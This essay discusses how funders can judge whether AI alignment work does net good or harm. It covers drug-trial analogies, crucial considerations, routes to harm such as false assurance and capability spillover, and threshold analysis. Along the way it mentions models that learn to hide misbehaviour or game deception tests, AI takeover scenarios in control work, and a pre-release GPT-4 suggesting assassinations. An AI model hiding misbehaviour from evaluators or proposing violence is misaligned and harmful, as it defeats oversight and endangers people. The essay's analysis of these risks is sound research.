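# Handling uncertainty about whether an alignment intervention helps or harms

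## What it means not to know whether a safety measure helps or harms

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them from causing serious harm. People in the field train models in new ways, test them for dangerous behaviour, publish their findings, advise governments and fund one another's projects. Nearly all of this work rests on some belief about the world. For example, a tool for detecting when a model is deceiving its users makes the company that runs it safer if the tool works. If it misses the cases that matter and the company trusts it anyway, the company may release a model it would otherwise have held back, leaving everyone worse off than they would have been without the tool. A funder deciding whether to pay for the tool may have no good way of telling which of these will happen.

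An *intervention* here means any deliberate piece of alignment work, whether a training method, a research programme, a publication or a career choice. Its *comparator* is what would happen without it, which usually differs from the present state of affairs. For example, if a researcher keeps a result private, another group may publish it four months later, in which case the researcher's choice affects little beyond those four months. *Net benefit* is the good an intervention does, minus its harm and its cost, relative to the comparator and measured in a single unit, such as lives or percentage points of risk. The *sign* of an intervention is positive if its net benefit is above zero and negative if it is below.

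One can be unsure about the size of an effect but sure of its sign. Suppose a project costs 10 units and will do between 20 and 200 units of good, so its net benefit is between 10 and 190. That range is wide, but every value in it is better than the zero net benefit of doing nothing, so the uncertainty is no reason to leave the project undone. It may still matter a great deal to a funder choosing between this project and a rival. Now suppose the project might instead do 50 units of harm, so its net benefit is between −60 and 190. Doing nothing is now better in some possible outcomes, and the funder has to ask how likely those outcomes are.

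Even a project that cannot hurt anyone has a negative net benefit if it costs 10 units and does 5 units of good, so doubt about how much good it does can become doubt about whether its net benefit is positive. This is the familiar risk of wasting money. A project that achieves its goal and still leaves the world worse off is a harder case.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medicine has a well-documented example. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death, and doctors often treated them with drugs that steady the rhythm (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). The reasoning was plausible. In the standard account, which *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship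 Bias* reproduces, the extra beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered quivering in which the heart stops pumping blood, so suppressing them should reduce deaths.

The trial tested this. Before the comparison began, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient to see whether they suppressed extra heartbeats. *Preliminary report* (1989) states that one of three drugs did so in 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75 percent), and only these patients were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 56 of the 730 patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, against 22 of the 725 taking placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

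After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to the final count summarised in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about 48 additional deaths for every thousand people treated. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Echt and colleagues attributed 43 deaths to arrhythmia in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

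A doctor without a placebo group might have noticed nothing wrong. Patients' heart recordings improved on the drugs, and the usual warning signs were missing, because fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were about as common as on placebo. Some heart attack survivors die in any case, so a doctor could easily have blamed a death on the disease. The harm showed up only when the investigators compared deaths on the drugs with deaths on placebo. When they published, they still did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

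The extra beats were a measured target that stood in for survival, the outcome doctors cared about. The target improved while survival worsened. Alignment researchers also depend on stand-ins, such as a model's score on a test for deception, because nobody can run a trial with catastrophes as the endpoint. That score may rise because the model has become more honest or because it has become better at passing the test.

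The trial's result can be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's later history, accepts the result and the official warning that followed, but argues that doctors then overextended them to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial had never enrolled. Evidence that a drug harms one group of patients is weak evidence about its effect on another, and withholding a useful drug also does harm.

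### Crucial considerations

A *crucial consideration* is a fact or argument that, once considered, "would overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach" about where to direct effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the term in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), a talk given in Oxford. He describes a hiker with a map and a compass who is working out how much water to pour away to travel lighter, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The calculations about water may have been correct, but they no longer help because the needle might be pointing anywhere. For a decision about a single intervention, a crucial consideration is any fact or argument that would reverse that decision.

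Such considerations can come in sequences, each reversing the last. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology, meaning engineering at the scale of molecules. The first consideration favors funding, because nanotechnology promises better medicine and clean energy. The second opposes it, because nanotechnology could also yield new weapons of mass destruction. The third favors funding again, because somebody will develop it sooner or later and it is better that responsible people get there first. The fourth opposes it, because the responsible people are already ahead and more money would only bring the danger sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

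If nobody prepares seriously for nanotechnology until a very large project to develop it is under way, then one should launch the project at once. A project that starts early has less existing work to build on and takes longer to finish, which leaves more years for serious preparation. But it would be better for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to arrive first, since it could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove the dangers of superintelligence. So one should oppose funding the project after all. However, opposing it would antagonise the scientists whose cooperation one needs to make the technology safer.

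None of these steps is silly, and someone who stopped at any of them would have had a reason to feel confident. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the sequence ends where he left it. One of several explanations he offers is a lack of feedback. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and have learned what works, but nobody has experience steering events over billions of years.

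Bostrom uses "sign" to mean whether we want more or less of something, and he was willing to guess the sign of quite a few things. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware and faster progress on the control problem, which is the problem of keeping a very capable AI under control. He found the sign of economic growth very difficult to tell. He advises avoiding hasty actions that nobody can undo and looking for missing considerations. When a dramatic new argument appears, he recommends changing course by less than it seems to justify, because another one will probably follow.

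### Karnofsky's odds

Eleven years later, Holden Karnofsky was unsure whether even the sort of work Bostrom had wanted to speed up would do good. Karnofsky cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and now works at the AI company Anthropic. Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025 for the 80,000 Hours episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin asked whether someone choosing a well-defined safety project could be 60 percent confident of doing good, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," Karnofsky replied. He expected the figure to get closer to "50+ε%", or barely above half, as people discovered more considerations. His reasons included the risks of creating false reassurance and of helping the wrong people gain control of AI.

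These odds are about efforts to improve the whole future of humanity, and Karnofsky agreed that 60 to 40 becomes more reasonable as the scope shrinks. He also said that giving out bed nets against malaria would come out very close to 50/50 if judged by its effects on all future generations. So a good part of the doubt comes from counting effects that far ahead. Some of it is specific to AI, where, as Karnofsky pointed out, almost any goal has a coalition working towards the opposite one.

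*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Luc Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) opens by attributing to Karnofsky the belief that there is "a 49% chance his actions are making things worse." That is more exact than anything he said. "Worse than 51/49" sets an upper limit on the chance of doing good but gives no figure for the chance of doing harm. Wiblin, whose question prompted the remark, had also grouped neutral results with harmful ones, and he thought most safety work would probably turn out not to matter either way. Brinkman and colleagues do quote Karnofsky's actual words in a footnote.

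The paraphrase also makes it easy to miss that Karnofsky recommends the work. He called AI probably the most important thing to work on, though not by orders of magnitude, precisely because the sign is so uncertain, and he closed the interview by urging listeners to look for a job in the field. (He is married to one of Anthropic's founders and so has a large financial stake in the company. A reader might hold that against the career advice, though hardly against the admission about the odds.)

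How can anyone recommend a bet that is barely better than a coin toss? The usual answer is *expected value*, the average result of a choice once each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. To find it, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a project has a 51 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm:

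0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = 51 − 49 = 2

The expected value is 2 units. That is small compared with the 100 at stake, but if each unit is large enough, 2 units may be more than a safer project in another field could achieve.

The odds alone determine whether a project is a good bet only if the possible good and the possible harm are about equally large. If the probabilities stay the same but the possible harm is 110 units, the expected value is 51 − 53.9, or −2.9, and the project is a bad bet even though it is more likely to help than hurt. Karnofsky gave only odds, so his statement is not enough to judge whether a particular project is worth doing. Anthony DiGiovanni, who collected this and similar remarks in *Quotes*, goes further and doubts that anyone can weigh the effects precisely enough to determine even the sign of the expected value without making an arbitrary judgment.

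Wiblin raised a different worry. He suggested that if twice as many people worked on every kind of safety project, the chance of a better outcome would surely be higher than 51 percent. Karnofsky agreed, because noise shrinks as the sample grows. For example, suppose each project does one unit of good with probability 0.51 and otherwise does one unit of harm. If the projects are independent, a thousand of them will do more good than harm about 73 percent of the time, and ten thousand will do so about 98 percent of the time. But if the projects share a mistaken premise, they will fail together, and adding more of them will not help. Karnofsky himself suggested that one such premise might be that humans ought to stay in control of the future at all.

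### Health technology assessment

Health systems routinely have to make choices of this kind and have developed methods for doing so. In *health technology assessment*, a health system works out what a drug, device, test or programme is worth compared with the existing alternatives, given its effects, its costs and the uncertainty about both. Officials use the assessment to decide whether to pay for the technology. INAHTA, an international network of assessment agencies, has 54 members in 33 countries, and their work supports decisions that affect more than a billion people.

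Officials who decide whether to adopt medical treatments can hardly ever wait for certainty, so their methods suit other choices that cannot wait for it. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA* points out that adopting a treatment early may spread useless or harmful care, while holding it back may deny patients something that later proves effective. Karl Claxton, who led a University of York project on these decisions, holds that further evidence can reduce uncertainty about a treatment but never entirely remove it. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an invented example in which two years of further research save 435.5 years of good health through better decisions but lose 127.4 while patients wait.

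The central step is to separate two questions: whether to adopt a measure on the existing evidence, and whether to demand more research to inform later decisions. *A rational framework for decision making* (2002), written for the body that advises the National Health Service in England on treatments, makes this distinction for health technologies. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, illustrate it with a statistician who has to catch a train. One bus gets to the station on time in 70 percent of cases and the other in 67 percent, but the data are so limited that the difference could easily be due to chance. The statistician should still take the first bus, because the decision has to be made now, nothing else important separates the two, and the only alternative to picking the apparent winner is to flip a coin. It would also be sensible to write down the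 journey time for use on the next trip.

Vickers and colleagues argue that once every harm and benefit is on one scale, the best option is the one with the highest expected score, however narrow the margin, and that uncertainty bears on whether to gather more evidence. They are wary of calls for further research, because people often make them to avoid a decision, as happened with curbs on tobacco. A funder of alignment work can also ask which option scores best and whether to learn more. But the funder seldom has a placebo group, so it will have to use judgement to estimate many of the numbers that a health agency can take from a trial.

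## Stating the decision and listing what could reverse it

A funder who asks whether interpretability is good will not get an answer worth acting on. Interpretability is research into what goes on inside an AI model when it produces an output, and different projects in the field have different users and carry different risks. The funder has to narrow the question until the answer settles what to do next. A *decision statement* does this by naming who decides, between which options, by when, against which comparator and in what unit of outcome. One for an interpretability project might read:

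> The board of a foundation must decide by 31 March whether to give a university team $2 million to build a tool that detects deception from a model's internal activity. It can give the money unconditionally, give it on condition that outsiders measure how often the tool fails, or decline. If it declines, the money will go to the next project on its list, and the team will probably build a cheaper tool a year later. The board will judge each option by how much, in percentage points, it raises or lowers the probability that an AI system kills more than a million people before 2040.

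The options include a conditional grant because some harms are easy to remedy, and a board that considers only yes and no may reject a project that one condition would have made safe. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments, foundations and other bodies that support alignment work in the public interest. The remedies it suggests include outside audits and sharing certain findings only with groups that work on reducing risk.

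The comparator is easy to get wrong. Guest and colleagues point out that AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their models more useful. Public money for alignment work that mainly does this may therefore just replace money the companies would have spent. The unit also needs thought, because a probability of mass death leaves out the welfare of AI systems and who holds power afterwards. The board may want to leave these out, but it should do so deliberately.

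### Routes to harm

Once the board has written down the decision, it can list the facts that might reverse it. A good place to start is *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), which collects the dangers Schmied takes seriously. Schmied still puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at about 60 percent, but admits that this figure could easily change.

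*Capability spillover* occurs when safety work unintentionally helps make AI more powerful, or powerful sooner. A safety technique may make existing models more useful, which speeds up further progress, or a safety finding may show developers how to build stronger ones. Guest and colleagues add that a company may divert resources meant for safety, and that alignment work may make people keener to build capable systems. The most notorious case on Schmied's list is that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If faster progress leaves less time to solve the remaining problems, the work helps overall only if its improvement to safeguards outweighs the harm from the lost time.

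Safety work can also bring a release forward without making any model more capable. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, assumes that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of a model while they can see an unsolved problem with it. Once researchers solve the visible problems, the leaders go ahead, even though problems they cannot see or understand remain. One commenter doubted that leaders would hold back, since the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after that company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release models with visible faults anyway, fixing those faults makes the released models safer without bringing their release forward.

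*False assurance* does harm only if it leads somebody to drop a precaution. A deception detector that misses the cases that matter, for example, does no harm this way if the company was going to release the model regardless. Karnofsky describes a related danger in *Quotes*. People may get so excited about one approach to alignment that they try it instead of another that would have worked.

A safety improvement can do harm even when nobody is mistaken about it. Guest and colleagues call this a "dangerous valley". Suppose releasing a model would do 20 units of good, of which its developer would get 10. An accident would do 500 units of harm, of which the developer would bear 50. If the chance of an accident is 30 percent, the developer expects to lose 15 units and gain 10, so it does not release the model. Alignment work then cuts the chance to 10 percent. The developer now expects to lose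 5 units and gain 10, so it releases the model. Society gains 20 units but loses 50 on average, which leaves it 30 units worse off than if the model had not been released. Whether the alignment work helps or harms depends on how much of the harm from an accident falls on the developer, and on whether a regulator could block the release.

Campaigners may tie AI safety to one political side, leading the other to oppose measures it might have accepted. This *political polarisation* is a serious harm if the issue would otherwise have stayed nonpartisan, but a much smaller one if the parties were going to split over AI anyway.

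*Concentration of power* is harder to avoid, because some obvious ways to prevent one disaster make another more likely. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member also included in *Quotes*, observes that a few leading companies are easier to coordinate and regulate than many. But if this works, a very small number of people end up holding an extremely powerful technology, and Toner thinks such arrangements have gone badly in the past. Spreading the technology widely, however, lets more people misuse it. So the decision depends on how likely humans are to lose control of AI, compared with how likely the people in control are to abuse it. Wiblin notes that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Concentrating power may be justified at the high end of that range, but at the low end it creates more danger than it removes.

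Technical work can add to the same problem, because a controller who wants to do harm can do more of it with a model that reliably does what they want. Guest and colleagues give an example from the making of GPT-4. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and only then trained it to be harmless. A tester posing as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress tried the earlier version, which OpenAI never meant to release. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them.

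Two of Schmied's routes involve the AI systems themselves. If powerful systems behave much like human characters, strict control could turn them against their "oppressors", and a safety team would then have caused the hostility it was trying to prevent. This risk depends largely on how humanlike their behaviour turns out to be, though Schmied thinks relations could deteriorate for other reasons too. The systems may also be *moral patients*, meaning beings whose welfare counts for its own sake. In that case control measures could harm them, so anyone deciding on such measures needs to know whether the systems can suffer and whether the measures would make them suffer.

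The last way growth could do harm is through *loss of integrity* in the field. As AI safety grows and becomes a profession, its members may have more to lose by admitting errors or criticising an employer, so mistakes go uncorrected for longer. Growth is harmful in this way if the loss of honesty outweighs the gain in ability.

Schmied left out several factors as minor. One is the worry that cautious developers will slow down and let reckless ones take the lead, which seemed less pressing once Anthropic had moved ahead. Leaving it out may be fair for the field as a whole, but a company deciding whether to pause on its own would have to put it near the top of its list.

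### A three-part causal check

A general list will never fit a particular project exactly. DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025), sets out a check that begins with the project's own plan, and credits the idea to Anni Leskelä. The check treats an intervention as an attempt to push some *target variable*, such as the probability that AI systems take power from humans, in a chosen direction. It then asks:

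1. Would moving the target in that direction make things better overall?
2. Would the intervention move the target in that direction?
3. Would it also move anything else, by enough to outweigh the benefit?

A plan that satisfies the first point has *outcome robustness*, and one that satisfies the other two has *implementation robustness*. People often forget to check for one of these.

In public health, *Development of an overarching framework* (Stratil, Biallas and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates "paradoxical effects", which run opposite to the intended direction, from effects on unrelated outcomes. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* gives an example of a paradoxical effect, in which a British school improvement programme called Achievement for All set back pupils' reading progress in a trial. Wells in Bangladesh had a harmful effect on an unrelated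 outcome. They reduced deaths from diarrhoea, which people had been catching from dirty surface water, but the groundwater exposed an estimated 40 million people to harmful amounts of arsenic.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the check to *AI control*, which is work on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are trying to. The target is the probability that AI systems displace humans and go on to settle space. Suppose control work lowers this by 2 percentage points. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to a future run by benevolent humans, 0.1 to a future run by malevolent humans and 0.9 to everything else. On an arbitrary scale, the AI-run future is worth 0.7, the benevolent human one 2, the malevolent one −0.2 and everything else 0. The effect of the work is then:

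−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent human future is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the total falls to −0.0122. This happens even though the work changed its target exactly as planned, because the target did not matter in the way the work's designers assumed.

The other two questions can also reverse the answer. Companies that install control measures may grow complacent, which would raise the risk of AI takeover. In a second set of numbers, changing a half-point fall in that risk to a half-point rise, with the added probability taken from the "everything else" futures, turns a total of +0.0005 into −0.0045. Control work might also affect relations between great powers and make a war with new weapons more likely. In a third set, takeover risk falls by 0.2 points. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans and −0.0003 if most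 of it goes to other bad futures.

DiGiovanni acknowledges making these numbers up. They show that the sign can flip within a range of guesses, but they are not evidence about which guess is right. The sign also depends heavily on the unit. DiGiovanni counts the whole future of the universe, so it matters whether humans would make better use of it than AI systems would. The foundation's board chose to count the chance of a mass-casualty disaster before 2040, so lowering that chance is good by definition. The board can therefore skip the first question and spend its time on the other two. Answering the third may still show that the board's unit is too narrow, for instance if the tool would help a government watch its citizens.

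### Finding the factors one has missed

People who want to carry out a project tend to think of reasons for it, while risk-averse people tend to think of reasons against it. DiGiovanni adds that everyone is limited by who they happen to talk to and what they read. No search will find every factor, but bringing in people with different blind spots helps.

Opponents have already identified some of what could reverse a decision. The commenter who doubted that leaders would hold back a flawed model identified the fact on which Dai's argument depends, and both sides could then look for evidence about it. A funder can similarly pay a critic to make the best case against a grant before approving it. Guest and colleagues also suggest formal red-teaming, in which people look for a plan's weaknesses.

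A team can also criticize its own plan by holding a *premortem*, in which members imagine before they start that the project has failed, and explain why. Klein (2007), who recommends the method in *Performing a project premortem*, thinks it restrains people who are too invested in a plan and rewards those who raise a weakness nobody else has mentioned. Veinott and colleagues tested it in 2010 by asking 178 university students to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That is an improvement only if the students were overconfident to begin with.

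In the studies that *Problems with Premortems* (2021) summarises, people blamed the imagined failure on bad luck and other things outside their control more than on their own skill or effort. A team building a deception detector might therefore write that companies ignored its warnings, and forget to ask whether the warnings were wrong. The usual premortem instruction also leaves out the case that matters most here, a project that does its immediate job and still causes harm, as the heart drugs did. So the team should run the exercise again, this time imagining that the tool works as designed, companies everywhere have adopted it, and the world is worse off, and then explain why.

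*'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) proposes a more systematic method for public health. Planners often draw a *logic model*, a diagram of how a programme's activities should lead to the results they want. A *dark logic model* shows how the same activities could lead to harm. To fill it in, planners consider how people and institutions might react unexpectedly, look at what happened in similar programmes, and consult people who know local conditions. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, a trial of community "alcohol health champions", used this method to draw its model, working through five categories of harm. The foundation's board could ask what companies did after earlier safety tools gave good results, and ask the staff who approve releases what they would do with a clean result from this one.

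Interviewers can ask practitioners directly whether their work could backfire. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety specialists on behalf of the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, and how it would do so. He then asked, "Could this backfire in some way?", often narrowing the question to whether the work could speed up the development of AI capabilities. Respondents commonly objected to that way of thinking, saying that any useful safety research could in principle speed up AI and that doing none was hardly an option.

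Ajeya Cotra thought that work which adds raw power without improving understanding or control is harmful, while work that greatly improves either is worth doing even if it speeds up AI development. Cotra compared AI developers to people driving through fog in a landscape with piles of gold, spikes and a cliff at the end. Clearing the fog lets them drive faster towards the gold, but it is still right if they are generally heading for the spikes and the cliff. Richard Ngo preferred to separate "engineering", which makes systems as powerful as possible as fast as possible, from "science", which helps people predict what the next system will do. Because Ngo treated the value of understanding as almost an axiom, this distinction is little help to anyone who wants to know whether a particular discovery could do harm.

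The answers on policy were more specific. Ben Cottier conceded that regulation could slow careful countries and let a reckless one build human-level AI first. Holly Elmore accepted that public campaigning might make AI safety a partisan issue but thought the benefits were greater. She also suspected that much of the field's behind-the-scenes work had done net harm. Nora Belrose argued that a pause in AI development would backfire by forcing alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models, making progress more sudden once the pause ended, and driving research to places with looser rules. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, said when asked about past mistakes that the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world."

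The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks. Six respondents favoured it and two opposed it. These counts are minimums because McLean did not raise every topic in every interview. The sample was also small and skewed. Everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several respondents criticised that organisation. McLean's rewording drew full answers about capability spillover but only scattered remarks about the other routes to harm. An interviewer with the same aim would do better to ask an open question first and then ask about each route by name.

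### Sorting the list

By this stage the board may have listed thirty factors, most of which will not change its decision. To sort them, it can take each factor in turn, assume that it is true and everything else goes well, and ask whether the project would then do harm or only less good. For example, the grant achieves less if another team is likely to build the same detector, but it may do more harm than good if companies would rely on the detector and drop better safeguards.

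Suppose the detector does 40 units of good on average by catching faults and 30 units of harm through false assurance, provided that companies adopt it and nobody else would have built it. Each of those conditions has a one in two chance of holding, independently of the other, so the project makes a difference one time in four. Its expected net benefit before costs is:

0.25 × (40 − 30) = 2.5

Doubts about adoption and about rival teams shrink this figure but cannot make it negative, because a tool that nobody uses cannot mislead anybody. They can still be reason to decline if the grant costs more than 2.5 units. If the harm from false assurance is 50 units instead of 30, the result is −2.5, and the board should decline even if the tool is free. Scaling down the good but not the harm is a mistake. With the original figures, it would give 0.25 × 40 − 30 = −20, and a mildly useful project would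 look disastrous.

Some facts would make one intervention less valuable and another harmful. Schmied notes that if AI systems are moral patients, preventing human extinction becomes substantially less valuable, presumably because beings that matter would still exist afterwards. The same fact could make an otherwise beneficial control measure harmful.

Double counting is an easy mistake with a list like this one. Dai's early release, false assurance and the dangerous valley all end with a company releasing a model too soon. A board that estimates the damage from each and adds up the results may count the same deaths three times. It should list the premature release once and estimate how much the project changes the probability of that release through all three routes combined.

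Boards also go wrong by listing only harms. *Evaluating unintended consequences* uses the term "unintended consequences" for good side effects as well as bad ones, and a list like Schmied's, which deliberately covers only harms, needs to be paired with a list of benefits. For example, anyone judging the decision to found OpenAI has to count both. Five of McLean's respondents thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, but Jamie Bernardi suggested that OpenAI might have done good overall, because the wide release of ChatGPT gave people experience with AI and set off a rush of interest among policymakers.

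Finally, it is better to compare a project with what would probably happen without it than with an ideal world. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, complained to McLean that the company Conjecture was opposing sensible proposals because they did not go far enough. His example was responsible scaling policies, in which developers promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Such a policy can fall well short of the ideal and still be better than what would happen without it. Conjecture's objection is stronger if a weak policy makes a strong one less likely. The dispute is then about what governments and companies would otherwise do, and both sides can look for evidence on that.

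## Finding how likely or large a harm must be to change the decision

Once a board has listed the facts that could reverse its decision, it can work out how likely each one must be to change that decision. Suppose a funder is considering whether to pay for a training method that removes a model's visible misbehaviour, such as lying to users or cheating on tasks. After the training, the model behaves well in every test. If the misbehaviour is gone, the grant yields 10 points of net benefit. If the model has only learned to hide it, the developer will trust the model with work it should not be doing, and the grant yields −30 points. Both figures account for the cost of the grant. Not funding yields 0.

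Let p be the probability that the model is hiding its misbehaviour. The expected net benefit of funding is then:

10(1 − p) − 30p

If p is 0.1, this comes to 6 and the funder should pay. If p is 0.4, it comes to −6 and the funder should decline. *Threshold analysis* finds the point in between at which the two choices are equally good:

10(1 − p) − 30p = 0
10 = 40p
p = 0.25

The funder should pay if the chance of hiding is below 25 percent and decline if it is above. For any benefit and harm, the same steps give the threshold, written p*:

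p* = benefit / (benefit + harm)

If the harm is 10 points instead of 30, the threshold rises to 0.5. If the harm is 90 points, the threshold falls to 0.1. It stays above zero however large the harm is, so the possibility of a disaster is not enough by itself to rule out the grant. Even if the harm were 990 points, the grant would be worth making if the chance of hiding were below 1 percent.

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters in this formula. A funder can use it without knowing what a "point" is worth in lives or dollars, as long as they can say that being deceived would be about three times as bad as success would be good. If the money would otherwise go to a project worth 2 points, the training method has to be worth more than 2 points, instead of more than 0, and the threshold drops from 0.25 to 0.2.

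### Why the threshold comes before the estimate

Estimating p is hard, but the funder only needs to know whether it is above or below the threshold. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of hiding at 5 percent and another at 15 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of three, but both advisers should favour the grant, so the funder doesn't need to find out who is right. If they say 20 and 30 percent, their estimates differ by only a factor of 1.5 but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The advisers should then vote differently, and the funder has a reason to look into it.

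A drawback of working in this order is that an enthusiast who knows the threshold is 25 percent can keep their estimate below it. The funder can avoid this by asking for estimates from people who have not seen the calculation.

Sometimes the input that people argue about most does not affect the choice. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, serving customers, and capability research, which makes its models more powerful. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe without harming customers too much or delaying new capabilities too long. To do more safety research, the company can take computing power from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays the more powerful models, so which option does less harm depends on how much customers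 stand to gain once those models are finished. The company should take computing power only from customers if that gain is above a certain threshold, and from capability research as well if it is below.

Gan ran the model with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and again with a 25 percent chance, and the threshold was the same both times. Within this model, a pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree about where the computing power should come from even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The threshold did change with the cost of delay, how much more safety researchers would learn in the extra time, and how much customers value the service, so these would be more useful for them to argue about. Gan also found that, among the simplest rules, a company loses little by fixing its safety share before it knows how well the safety research will work. The exception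 is when safety research also advances capabilities, the spillover that worried many of the critics in the previous section.

### Thresholds in medicine

The method is best known from medicine. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Treatment helps the patient if the disease is present and harms the patient if it is not, so the doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above harm / (benefit + harm). This threshold is one minus the funder's, because the doctor's probability is the chance that the treatment helps and the funder's is the chance that the grant harms. With the payoffs in the funder's example, a doctor would need to be more than 75 percent sure of the diagnosis.

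Pauker and Kassirer also considered a test that is imperfect and may carry risks of its own, which gives the doctor two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between, where the result could change the decision and is worth the test's risks. A funder can apply the same reasoning to the value of learning p.

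People who write treatment guidelines use thresholds to deal with flawed evidence. They often rely on *network meta-analysis*, which combines trials of many treatments to compare even those that nobody has tested head to head. For example, a trial of A against B and a trial of B against C together give an estimate for A against C. But any of these trials may be biased, for instance because the patients knew which treatment they were getting. In *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016) asked how large the bias in each estimate would have to be to change the recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be.

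They tried this on 25 trials of weight-loss programmes, which provided ten comparisons between types of diet. Low-fat diets ranked first, with an average loss of 7.88 kg after a year compared with no diet, and low-carbohydrate diets were a close second. They then moved each of the ten estimates up and down in half-kilogram steps, one estimate at a time, and recalculated which diet ranked first after each step.

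Six of the estimates could be wrong by 5 kg in either direction without changing the recommendation. A seventh would have had to be wrong by 4.5 kg to change it, which the researchers thought implausible and which would have been inconsistent with the rest of the evidence. For the other three, an error of about 1 kg was enough to change the recommendation to low-carbohydrate diets, so anyone checking the recommendation can focus on those three comparisons.

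The second case was drugs for preventing hip fractures in people with or at risk of osteoporosis, where the best choice was risedronate. Caldwell and colleagues report that plausible bias in 6 of the 16 estimates could change that choice. This count overstates the problem because they set the limit of plausible bias at an error that would multiply the odds of a fracture by 1.65. They concede that this limit is very generous, since a broken hip is hard to misreport. Only three estimates would change the choice if they were off by a factor of 1.49 or less, two to teriparatide and one to ibandronate. Even errors of that size are larger than those found in earlier studies of bias in trials with such objective outcomes.

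The usual way to judge such evidence is to grade the quality of each comparison. Caldwell and colleagues compared these grades with the thresholds and found no apparent relation. For example, the diet comparison that would have had to be wrong by 4.5 kg to change the decision was graded "low". Poor evidence matters little if it concerns something that barely affects the choice, while a modest error in a decent estimate can change the choice if two options are nearly tied.

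In *Psychological interventions for harmful gambling*, Megnin-Viggars, Mavranezouli and colleagues (2026) updated an analysis they had first done for national guidance in England. They combined 52 trials with 9,013 participants and rated every trial low or very low in quality, mainly because participants knew what treatment they were getting, many dropped out, or the reports were vague about how investigators had assigned people to groups. Group cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment aimed at habits of thought and behaviour, came out best, and the threshold analysis suggested that this conclusion would hold despite the likely biases. This is encouraging for anyone who has to decide on poor evidence, though only 121 of the participants had been assigned to this therapy.

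Deciding whether a bias is plausible takes outside knowledge. Caldwell and colleagues leave this judgment to clinical experts and to research on the size of errors in past trials. Someone funding alignment work can ask experts too, but has much less evidence about past errors to consult.

### Break-even studies of spending on AI safety

Economists call the same calculation *break-even analysis* when the question is whether a benefit justifies its cost. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, applies it to such an investment. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), the aim is to find out whether the investment could be justified across various plausible assumptions about the risks, benefits and costs of AI. An October 2025 RAND report similarly examines what would have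 to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

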